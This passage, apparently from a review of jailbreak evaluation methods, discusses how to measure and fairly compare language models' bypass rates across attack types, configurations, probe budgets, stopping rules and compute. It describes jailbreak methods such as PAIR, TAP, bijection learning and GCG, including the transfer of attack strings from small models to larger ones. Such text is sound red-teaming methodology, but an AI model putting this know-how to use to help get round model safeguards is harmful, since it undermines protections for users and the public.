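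A fixed set measures resistance only to attacks that already exist, but real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A model whose developer has blocked the standard wordings may score very well on a fixed set and still be little safer.

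When testers adapt attacks to each target, the results also depend on the attacker's effort. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that run over several messages, notes that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry, or a larger search budget. Testers can control for this by giving every target the same attacker, tools and number of tries, and by testing the finished attack on new requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also stresses that its four models faced identical conditions.

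Effort is harder to equalise with human attackers, because they prefer to attack some models over others. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random names, different for each participant, so that the first model on the list was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, but participants could still switch freely between models, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successful attacks.

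A fixed set of attacks is the better basis for a ranking because its conditions are easier to verify. The testers should still adapt some attacks to each model, with equal effort for each, and publish the bypass rate for those attacks separately. If the two rates rank the models differently, the ranking from adapted attacks is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

### One attack, many configurations

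A named attack usually has parameters, such as the number of rounds or the template it starts from. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report results across these configurations, and they propose two measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best configuration is above the average one:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

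It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks:

$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of configurations, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ is the set of requests that configuration $v$ breaks, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all requests tested.

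They tried this on PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, using 100 requests from HarmBench. They ran each of three templates with one, two and three rounds of rewriting, for nine configurations. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. Union Coverage was 88%.

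Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates succeed on different requests. Their data support this less well than the paper suggests, because using three templates also means making three attempts. With one round of rewriting, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. If all requests were equally hard, three independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, of requests. Sending the best template three times might therefore have worked just as well.

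The VSM depends heavily on which configurations are included. Maple and colleagues' other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a letter code and then sends the request in that code. Across 36 configurations against Mistral-7B, the best success rate was 81%, the mean was 15.94% and the VSM was 0.803. But by their definition of the parameters, the best configuration leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't encoded. The same is true of five others, and among these six alone the mean is about 66% and the VSM falls to 0.19. Most of the other 30 had low success rates, perhaps because a small model can't read the code.

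The choice of attack configuration can also reverse a ranking. With all letters unchanged, the attack succeeded on 33% to 52% of requests against Qwen3-0.6B and 1% to 17% against Llama-3.1-8B. With eight letters changed, it succeeded 18 times in 600 against the Qwen model and 35 times in 600 against the Llama model. The second gap is small, but a survey using only the eight-letter code would have ranked the Qwen model as more resistant.

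A survey should therefore use the same list of configurations for every target and publish the rate for each, along with the mean, the best and the union. This takes almost no extra work once the testers have collected the replies. Maple and colleagues tested only small open models, so it remains uncertain how much configurations matter for the best-defended models.

### One message or a conversation

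Conley and Chang's survey for Cisco shows how much an attack's format can matter. In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one prompt, while in a multi-turn test the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the model's replies. Cisco sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 closed models, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table gives the success rates for some of the models.

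| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same single-turn bypass rate, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is more than twice Claude's. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, although about a third of single prompts got through. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would misjudge several of these models.

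The gap between the single-turn and multi-turn columns is harder to interpret than the differences within each column. Conley and Chang break down the single-turn results by content types such as hate speech and specialised advice, and the multi-turn results by categories such as murder and prompt extraction. If the two tests used different requests, some of the gap comes from that difference. *MultiBreak* (2026), another benchmark for multi-turn attacks, handles this better by building its single-turn prompts from the same harmful intents as its conversations. It also found that conversations exposed more weaknesses.

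Cisco's team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, which may have made the test harder for the models they had already jailbroken. The analysis also reused existing verdicts instead of judging the replies again. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. None of this makes the figures wrong, but someone outside Cisco should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

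### Settings that change the target

Turning reasoning on, so that the model works through a problem before answering, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate by 44.83 percentage points. But *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries and found that reasoning made all of them less safe. The largest model's share of harmful answers rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. Since the effect can go either way, testers can't correct for it afterwards.

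Dziemian and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, to be fair to models that lack it, but three of their 13 models ran with it on. Switching it off everywhere may mean testing a configuration that few customers use. When the budget allows, it is better to treat the two modes as separate targets. Otherwise, each model should run in its default mode, with the mode printed beside its name.

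*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four fairly small models with different temperatures and random seeds, and found that 18% to 28% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance. When the model always took its most likely next word, a single reply agreed with the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, agreement fell to 90.3%. A low temperature therefore gives steadier results, but it is the wrong choice if the service normally runs at a higher one. Temperature also affects a best-of-K rate much more than a single-attempt rate, as the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues showed.

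The choice of system prompt and filters depends on whose risk the survey measures. Cisco tested models without system prompts or content filters, which suits a company that will build its own product on a bare model. Someone choosing a finished chatbot should want the filters on. It is a mistake to test one developer's bare model against another's filtered service and present the result as a comparison of models.

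Finally, the testers need to record the exact model version and the date of every probe, because a service can change while its name stays the same. Even a model run on the tester's own computer can give puzzling results. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studied attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's memory. With one defence in place, the attack on Qwen-3-32B succeeded 0 times out of 40 in April 2026 but every time in June, apparently with the same settings. A re-run in October matched April, with no successes in seven attempts. The researchers could tell that the June result was the anomaly only because they had kept dated records and the model's digital fingerprint.

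### Probes without a usable reply

Some probes will fail for technical reasons, and a filter will block others before the model can answer. Counting all of these as refusals makes an unreliable service look safe. Suppose 600 probes produce three bypasses and 120 time-outs. The bypass rate is 0.5% if the time-outs count as refusals, but three in 480, or 0.63%, if they are left out. Testers need a rule for technical failures and one for filtered probes before they start.

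| Event | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time-out, outage or rate limit | Send the same probe again, up to a fixed number of times, then record it as missing |
| Filter blocks the request or the reply | A failed attack if the target includes the filter, missing if the target is the bare model |
| Empty reply | A failed attack, once the testers have ruled out a technical fault or a length limit |
| Attacking model refuses to write the attack | No probe took place, so report it separately |

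Testers should resend a probe only after a technical failure. If they also resend blocked probes, the target faces extra attempts, and the single-attempt rate moves towards a best-of-K rate. Empty replies should be checked because a reasoning model may use up its length limit before it starts to answer. A judge can also wrongly count them as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues report that the judge in Huang's study did this with some replies that contained only an end-of-text marker or a placeholder for an unknown word, until Huang's team filtered them out.

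It isn't always obvious when a provider's filter has intervened. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which tests whether defences carry over between models, excludes any result where a defence cuts the success rate on a target from above 30% to exactly zero, attributing the zero to the provider's filter. A rule fixed in advance is better than case-by-case judgement, but this one would also exclude a defence that really worked perfectly. An error code from the provider, where there is one, is stronger evidence of filtering.

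Missing probes can also be unevenly spread. If a service times out mainly on long attacks, and long attacks are the ones that work, leaving those probes out understates its bypass rate. The testers should publish the number of missing probes for each target and repeat the comparison using only the request-attack pairs that every target completed.

### The order of the probes

Testing models one after another is convenient, but it mixes up differences between models with changes over time. Suppose two models run behind the same commercial filter and each has a bypass rate of 2%, until a filter update halfway through the survey cuts both rates to 1%. If the testers finish model A before the update and start model B after it, A appears to have twice B's bypass rate. If they alternate between the models throughout, both average 1.5%.

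The simplest way to alternate between targets is to work in small blocks. In each block, testers send one combination of request and attack to every target, in random order and close together in time. They also randomize the order of the blocks, because a provider may tighten its controls on an account that keeps sending harmful requests, which would make the attacks tested last look weaker than they are. Each single-turn probe should start a new conversation so that an earlier refusal can't influence the next reply.

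## Setting the probe budget for each model

Randomised blocks treat the models alike only if the testers complete every block, and often they don't. One model may cost ten times as much per reply as another, or its provider may cap the number of requests per day. Testers may stop once they have found a bypass, drift towards targets that interest them, or push harder on a model they already suspect. Budgets can be uneven outside safety work too. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that, in tests of code-writing models, the StarCoder team drew 200 answers per problem from open models but only 20 from models it reached through an API. Uneven budgets can make equally resistant models look different, and which one looks worse depends on what the testers report.

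### Short tests and long tests

As with model A in the first example, a short test can miss a weakness. A model with a true bypass rate of 1% has a 55% chance of showing no bypasses in 60 probes ($0.99^{60}$) but only a 0.2% chance in 600, so it may look safe only because it was expensive to test and got fewer probes.

Unequal probe budgets distort best-of-K rates more. If two models each have a 1% bypass rate per try, but one gets 10 tries per request and the other gets 100, the formula given earlier yields best-of-K rates of 9.6% and 63%.

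Comparisons of attacks show the same effect in real data. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, ran 11 attacks with up to 100 calls to the target per request. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, broke 60.5% of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which keeps sending randomly altered copies of the request, broke 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random alterations started behind a trained attacking model but had overtaken it by 15 tries. If a study gave one attack five tries and the other 100, the ranking could depend on which attack got more tries.

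Extra effort on a suspect model has much the same effect when testers search for a universal jailbreak. If each new attack idea has a 2% chance of being universal, ten ideas give an 18% chance of finding one and fifty give 64%. If testers find a universal jailbreak in D but not in E, the reason may therefore be only that they suspected D and tried more ideas on it.

### Stopping when something happens

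Suppose testers probe a model until the first bypass, on probe number $T$, and report $1/T$ as its bypass rate. This looks harmless, since the expected value of $T$ is $1/p$. But the average of $1/T$ is not one over the average of $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t}\,p(1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For a true rate of 1%, this comes to 4.7%. The average is too high because some tests stop very early by chance. One test in a hundred ends on its first probe and gives a rate of 100%, and nearly one in ten gives a rate of 10% or more. On average, a model whose test stops at the first bypass looks almost five times as weak as a model with the same true rate and a fixed 600 probes.

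Testers who want to stop on bypasses can keep probing until they reach a preset number $r$, at least two, and estimate the bypass rate as $(r-1)/(T-1)$, where $T$ is the total number of probes. On average, this estimate equals the true rate. The last probe is always a bypass under this rule, so it carries no information about the rate and is left out of both counts. If the third bypass comes on probe 301, the estimate is 2/300, or 0.67%, whereas dividing 3 by 301 would give 1.0%.

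The bias runs the other way when testers stop probing each request at its first success and then pool all the probes. Many automated attacks stop this way to save money. Suppose half the requests in a set get through 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with up to 100 tries each. The average single-probe rate is 25.5%. But an easy request uses two probes on average and a hard one about 63, so hard requests account for most of the probes and the pooled rate is about 2.5%. Using only the first probe on each request avoids this bias but discards most of the data.

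A subtler version comes from following up on models that look weak. Suppose testers send every model 100 probes, then send 500 more to any model that showed a bypass. A model with a true bypass rate of 1% has a 37% chance of a clean first round, in which case its reported rate stays at 0%. Otherwise it gets the extra probes, and its pooled rate averages 1.1%. Across both cases, the reported rate averages 0.7%, which is too low. If the testers instead send the extra probes to models that came out clean, to confirm the result, the average is 1.3%, which is too high.

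### Equal totals, different mixes

Equal probe totals don't guarantee a fair comparison either. In this invented example, models D and E each get 2,000 probes, but the adaptive attack runs slowly on E, so the testers fill the rest of E's budget with probes from a fixed template.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed template | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 9 of 1,800 (0.5%) |
| Adaptive attack | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 16 of 200 (8.0%) |
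| Pooled | 52 of 2,000 (2.6%) | 25 of 2,000 (1.25%) |
| Weighted half and half | 2.6% | 4.25% |

D resists both attacks better than E, and yet its pooled rate is twice as high, because half of its probes were of the dangerous kind and only a tenth of E's were. The repair is to choose one mix for both models and apply it to the separate rates. With $\hat{p}_a$ the observed rate under attack $a$ and weights $w_a$ that add up to 1,

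$$\hat{p}_w = \sum_a w_a\,\hat{p}_a.$$

Equal weights put D ahead again, as the last row of the table shows. The same formula works for harm categories or request difficulty.

The mix of attackers also affects a model's measured bypass rate, which matters in competitions where participants pick their own targets. If experts succeed in 2% of attempts and beginners in 0.5%, a model that gets 80% of its attempts from experts will have a measured rate of 1.7%, while an equally resistant model that gets 20% from experts will have a rate of 0.8%.

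Weighting removes the bias but can't make up for probes that the testers didn't run. Half the weight in E's rate is on results from just 200 probes, so the rate's standard error is about 0.96 percentage points. Splitting E's 2,000 probes evenly would have reduced it to 0.44. If a model was never tested against an attack, weighting isn't possible, because there is no bypass rate for that attack.

Attack coverage differed across the three Anthropic models surveyed in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). The survey used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, PAP (which rewords a request once, persuasively) and H4RM3L (which applies fixed disguises such as encodings). PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8, but a software bug stopped it after 27 for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, which was added in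 a later round, Franco abandoned PAIR after the credits ran out and never started H4RM3L. In the table, an attempt is one complete attack on a request, however many messages it took.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAP | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
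| H4RM3L | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| Everything pooled | 1,315 of 66,954 (1.96%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.93%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |
| TAP and PAP only | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models by number of successful bypasses. Fable 5.1's pooled bypass rate is more than four times that of Opus 4.8, mainly because 70% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 were fixed disguises that almost never work. On the two families that all three models faced, Fable 5.1's rate is 1.4 times that of Opus 4.8. Franco rightly bases the three-way comparison on that last row.

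The order in that row doesn't depend on the weights, since Fable 5 has the lowest rate and Fable 5.1 the highest under both TAP and PAP. But the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 under TAP is only 0.23 points, and the newer attacking model used in the later round could account for all of it. Fable 5's 4.70% under PAIR comes from an incomplete run. Franco calls that rate a lower bound, but only the count of 177 successes is one, because the rate could have risen or fallen if the other 28 subcategories had been run.

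Restricting the comparison to shared attacks changes the quantity being estimated, so testers have to say what the average covers. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, just including requests sent without any attack lowered the mean success rate, as scored by the keyword judge, from 68.3% to 62.1%.

### Equal budgets, and cutting down to them

The easiest solution is to set the same number of probes for every cell (each combination of model, attack and request) before the survey starts. A small pilot will show the price and speed of each model. The testers can then choose a number they can afford on the most expensive model, even if that leaves money unspent on the cheaper ones.

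If the survey still breaks down, the testers can usually save the comparison by cutting every model to a common budget. Randomised blocks make this easy. If one model's credits run out after block 60 of 100, the testers keep only the first 60 blocks for every model. They must choose the cutoff from the schedule, without regard to the verdicts. The method also fails if the test ended early because of a bypass, for the reasons above.

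For best-of-K rates, testers can publish the whole curve of success rate against number of tries, as He and colleagues recommend. Readers can then compare any two models or attacks at any budget both reached. Some attacks run out of new prompts before they use up the budget. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, an attack with eight fixed templates has nothing new to try after eight calls, and He and colleagues carry its score at eight forward to larger budgets.

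### The subsampling estimate

Cutting extra repeats discards data, which is often unnecessary for best-of-K rates. If one model got 100 repeats per request and another got 10, the testers can average over every possible choice of 10 from the 100 instead of keeping an arbitrary 10.

For one request with $M$ probes and $k$ bypasses, there are $\binom{M}{N}$ ways to choose $N$ of the probes, and $\binom{M-k}{N}$ of these contain no bypass. The share of choices with at least one bypass is

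$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

With $M$ = 100 probes, $k$ = 2 bypasses and $N$ = 10, a random choice of 10 probes contains no bypass only if both bypasses are among the 90 left out. The chance of that is (90/100) × (89/99), or 81%, so the best-of-10 estimate is 19%. Averaging this estimate over requests gives the model's rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the estimate in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure how often a model solves a programming problem within $N$ attempts. They drew 200 answers per problem and reported results for $N$ up to 100.

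They also warn against the shortcut of putting the observed rate $k/M$ into the best-of-K formula. The shortcut's result is too low on average, by an amount that depends on $M$, although in the example it gives 18.3%, which is close enough. For a request with a true rate of 1%, the correct best-of-10 rate is 9.6%. The shortcut averages 9.2% with 100 probes and only 6.3% with 10, so if two models were equally safe, the one with fewer probes would look safer. The subsampling estimate averages 9.6% in both cases, though it is noisier with 10 probes. Unequal numbers of answers per problem, like StarCoder's 200 and 20, therefore need not bias a comparison if $N$ is no more than 20.

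The estimate assumes that the repeats are interchangeable. It doesn't apply to attacks like PAIR, where each attempt builds on the last, or to tests that stop at the first bypass. For a test that stops this way, the formula with $k$ = 1 and $N$ = 1 reduces to $1/M$, which averages 4.7% when the true bypass rate is 1%.

It also can't go beyond the data, since $N$ must not exceed $M$. Feng and colleagues offer a way to extrapolate. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to the observed counts. If $r_n$ is the measured best-of-$n$ rate, their preferred prediction for a larger budget $N$ is

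$$\hat{r}_N = 1-(1-r_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

With $\hat\alpha$ = 0.4, a model broken on 60% of requests within 100 tries would be broken on about 84% within 1,000. In their tests on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two targets and two judges, predictions of the bypass rate at 1,000 tries from the first 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The shortcut was off by 12.04 points because it treats any request not broken within 100 tries as unbreakable. Varying the number of tries at random from request to request also increased the errors, even when the average stayed the same.

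Using this formula on a very well-defended model would be risky. The true best-of-1,000 rates in those tests ran from 72% to 100%, so there were plenty of bypasses to fit. The formula also predicts that every request will eventually bypass the defences, since $(n/N)^{\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. That prediction is wrong if a filter blocks some requests every time.

### Plans that allow for looking

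Fixing every budget in advance can waste probes. If half of the first 50 probes jailbreak a model, there is little point in sending it 5,000 more. A fair alternative is to test in two stages. The testers send every model a small first batch and use the results only to set the size of that model's second batch. They then report bypass rates from the second batch alone. They have to write down the rule for setting its size before testing starts.

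Some testers will want to watch the results come in and stop when they are sure enough. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the interval's coverage holds for a number of queries set in advance and may fail if testers use the results to decide when to stop. Each look at the results adds another chance of error, so a standard test with a 5% error rate, applied at five evenly spaced points, has about a 14% chance of at least one error.

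What continuous checking needs is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that with 95% probability *all* contain the true rate, however many there are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work, gives a simple recipe. It shares out the permitted error $\delta$ over all possible sample sizes, allowing $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ at size $n$, and puts the upper bound at

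$$\hat{p}_n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The shares add up to $\delta$, so the guarantee covers every look. But this bound is nearly useless for low bypass rates. After 600 clean probes it is still 11.9%, and getting it below 1% would take roughly 140,000. The bound is this loose because its square root allows for as much random variation as a 50% rate would produce, when a rate near zero produces hardly any.

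A better bound comes from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the true rate is $u$ or higher. Each clean probe multiplies the gambler's money by $1+u$, and each bypass multiplies it by $u$. If the true rate is $p$, the average multiplier is $1+u-p$, which is at most 1 when the claim is true. A gambler who can't expect to gain has at most a one-in-twenty chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars. So whenever $n$ probes with $s$ bypasses make

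$$(1+u)^{n-s}\,u^{s} \ge 20,$$

the testers can rule out $u$ with 95% confidence, no matter how often they have looked. After 600 clean probes the bound is 0.50%, practically the same as for a test of fixed length. If one of the 600 was a bypass it is 1.24%, against about 0.8% for a fixed-length test. The difference is the price of being allowed to stop at any time. (The bet assumes that the probes come in random order and are not repeats of a few requests.)

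Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use bets of this kind to bound the chance that the next output fails in a way nobody has seen before, which is harder to bound. They average over stakes of different sizes, so that the gambler loses less on a single failure. Their bound permits repeated checking, and on records of real coding agents it was still tighter than a standard bound that doesn't. In a jailbreak survey, knowing this chance would help testers decide when to stop looking for new kinds of bypass, whereas knowing the bypass rate wouldn't.

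Testers with a valid bound still need a rule for when to stop. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule that stops when the upper bound falls to the permitted rate or the lower bound rises above it. A survey could do the same, with a maximum number of probes in case neither happens. The bound remains valid under such a rule, but the observed rate at the moment of stopping can still be biased, so testers who stop early should report the bound first.

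### Probes, money or computation

All of this assumes that an equal budget means an equal number of probes. It could also mean equal money or equal computation, and budgets that are equal by one measure can be very unequal by another.

If $3,000 has to cover three models that cost one, two and twelve cents a probe, splitting the money equally buys 100,000, 50,000 and about 8,300 probes. If all three had a true bypass rate of 0.01%, the most expensive model would have a 43% chance of showing no bypasses, and the cheapest almost none. Splitting the probes equally would give each model 20,000. An equal split of the money might be relevant to a criminal with a fixed budget, but the results would change whenever a provider changed its prices, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

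He et al. argue for matching the number of calls to the target model. Every attack on a closed model has to make these calls, while only some attacks use a second model or a judge. Providers also limit calls and may suspend an account for repeated harmful requests. Calls are also something anyone can count. The counting rules need to be strict, so He et al. include refusals, blocked replies and warm-up calls, and count ten replies returned in one batch as ten calls.

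Counts of calls to the target model leave out whatever the attacker does between those calls. One attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average over five targets, with 3.9 target calls per request, but it may call its own attacking model several times before each one. He et al. therefore record attacker calls separately. They acknowledge that neither count measures message length, price, or the human work of writing templates.

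*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring the budget in computation. It borrows from cryptography the idea that a system's strength is the work needed to break it, and measures that work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens (word fragments). The total for an attack includes the FLOPs used by the target, the attacking model if there is one, and the judge.

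Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models. Four were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 from successive stages of training, and three were sizes of Qwen2.5. The rest were Qwen3-4B, a version of it with extra safety training called SafeRL, and Qwen3-8B, which faced only attacks developed on a smaller model. The three attacks need very different amounts of computation. JailBroken picks from a handful of templates and needs only the target and the judge. PAIR also needs an attacking model. GCG, which searches for a string of characters, runs the target on 128 candidate strings at every step and also computes a gradient, so each step takes about as much computation as 131 passes through the target, before the target writes any reply. The tests used 200 HarmBench requests, up to ten queries for each and ten random seeds. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers plotted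 the share of requests broken against the average computation spent, and read off how much computation it took to break half the requests.

| Model | Attack | Broken within ten queries | TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) to break half |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | JailBroken | 99% | 8.2 |
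| Qwen2.5 7B | JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | JailBroken | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | JailBroken | 83% | 24.5 |

The top two rows show why the method is useful. Attacks succeed equally often on both models within ten queries, but breaking half the requests took three times as much computation on Tulu 3 as on the small Qwen model.

Among the Tulu 3 versions, the one trained only on example answers held up best. Later training stages weakened it, and the JailBroken attack's success rate rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%. PAIR succeeded less often against SafeRL than against plain Qwen3-4B (75% against 98%), but GCG succeeded more often (67% against 36%), perhaps because SafeRL's safety training used only natural-language attacks. The computation needed to jailbreak SafeRL varied about fivefold between categories of harm. GCG strings developed on the 0.5B model worked for 15% of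 requests on Qwen3-8B, so an attacker can do the compute-heavy part on a small model. Repeating the tests on JailbreakBench gave almost the same ranking of models, though that benchmark shares some requests with HarmBench.

### Does computation just measure size?

A larger model costs more to run, whether or not it is harder to jailbreak. If two models are both jailbroken on the third try and one is ten times the size of the other, the larger one will appear to need up to ten times the effort when effort is measured by running cost.

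The results largely confirm this worry. Qwen2.5 7B is about 15 times the size of the 0.5B version and took 20 times the computation under GCG. Size alone would explain a factor of about 15, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.3 for actual resistance. Under JailBroken, the larger model took only 2.8 times the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this to mean that size offers little protection against attacks that need little computation. But their judge has 8 billion parameters and uses the same amount of computation whatever the target, so it would lower the ratio even if size did offer protection.

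The problem looks even worse for the pair at the top of the table. Tulu 3 has 16 times the parameters of the small Qwen model, but jailbreaking it took only three times the computation. It probably took fewer steps, so the higher computation figure makes the easier target look harder.

Models of equal size are a cleaner test. Qwen3-4B and SafeRL had similar success rates under JailBroken, 86% and 83%, but breaking half the requests took about 16% more computation on SafeRL. On JailbreakBench the rates were 83% and 84%, and the difference in computation was 21%. So measuring computation can reveal a difference that success within ten queries does not, although the effect is modest. Some of it could come from longer replies, which also take more computation. Other differences are too small to interpret. The last two training stages of Tulu 3 both scored 58% under GCG on JailbreakBench. Their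 computation estimates, 483 and 494 TFLOPs, each have a margin of 20 or more, yet the paper describes the 11 extra TFLOPs for the final stage as a notable barrier.

The absolute figures also need some caution, because they don't follow from the paper's formula. The judge's input averages 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, according to the paper. A judge with 8 billion parameters would use about 29 TFLOPs to read 1,800 tokens, which is more than the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for breaking half the requests on the smallest model.

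A survey of commercial models faces two further obstacles. Outsiders don't know how large those models are, so they can't calculate the target's share of the compute. A compute count also leaves out work that somebody has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also measures attacks in FLOPs, acknowledges that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero FLOPs. It reasonably argues that developers soon patch such jailbreaks, but an attacker needs them to work only once.

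To rank safeguards, testers should give each model the same number of probes and use the same attacking model and judge throughout. They should also log the tokens and price of every call. Anyone who cares more about the money or compute an attack takes can then redo the comparison in dollars, or in FLOPs for models of known size, without sending more probes.

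## Choosing between repeats and more requests

With 1,000 probes per model, evaluators could test 1,000 requests once each or 50 requests 20 times each. The second plan gives a much less precise bypass rate than one might expect from 1,000 probes, but it lets evaluators answer questions that they couldn't answer with the first.

### Why one reply isn't enough

A target may refuse a request and then comply when sent the same request a minute later. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

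When a model words its reply differently, the verdict often changes too. *The Instability of Safety* reports 20 runs of each of 876 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, at four temperatures. The verdict from a single reply matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, rising to 95.1% with three replies and 97.8% with ten. Consistency depended on the type of request. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89% had fewer than 16 of their 20 verdicts in agreement, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. Some of the variation also came from the judge. On another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 154 requests each produced five identical replies at temperature zero, but the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests.

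The paper recommends at least three replies per request. That is good advice for labelling individual requests as safe or unsafe, but it doesn't carry over to a survey that reports an average. One reply is unreliable for judging a single request, but the errors cancel out over many requests. Taking a majority vote would make the average less accurate. If every request gets through 5% of the time, single replies give an average bypass rate of 5%, while the majority of three replies gives 0.7%, because at least two of the three must succeed.

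### How much a repeat is worth

Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. Suppose a survey sends $m$ requests $r$ times each, and let $x$ be the chance that a randomly chosen request gets through on one try. The variance of the observed bypass rate is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{mr}.$$

The first part is variation between requests, which depends on which requests happen to be in the set. The second is variation within requests, which comes from randomness in the replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. More repeats shrink only the second part, while more requests shrink both. In Miller's example, where success chances are uniform between 0 and 1, a second reply per question cuts the variance by a third, and adding more replies can never cut it by more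 than two thirds in total.

It is easier to plan a survey if the loss is expressed in probes. Define $\rho$ as the between-request share of the variance of a single probe:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}.$$

The denominator equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true bypass rate. Substituting $\rho$ into the first equation gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{mr}\,\bigl[1+(r-1)\rho\bigr].$$

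The fraction is the variance that $mr$ independent probes would have. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repeats inflate that variance. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent probes. The table shows this number for a hypothetical survey of 1,000 probes with $\rho$ = 0.3.

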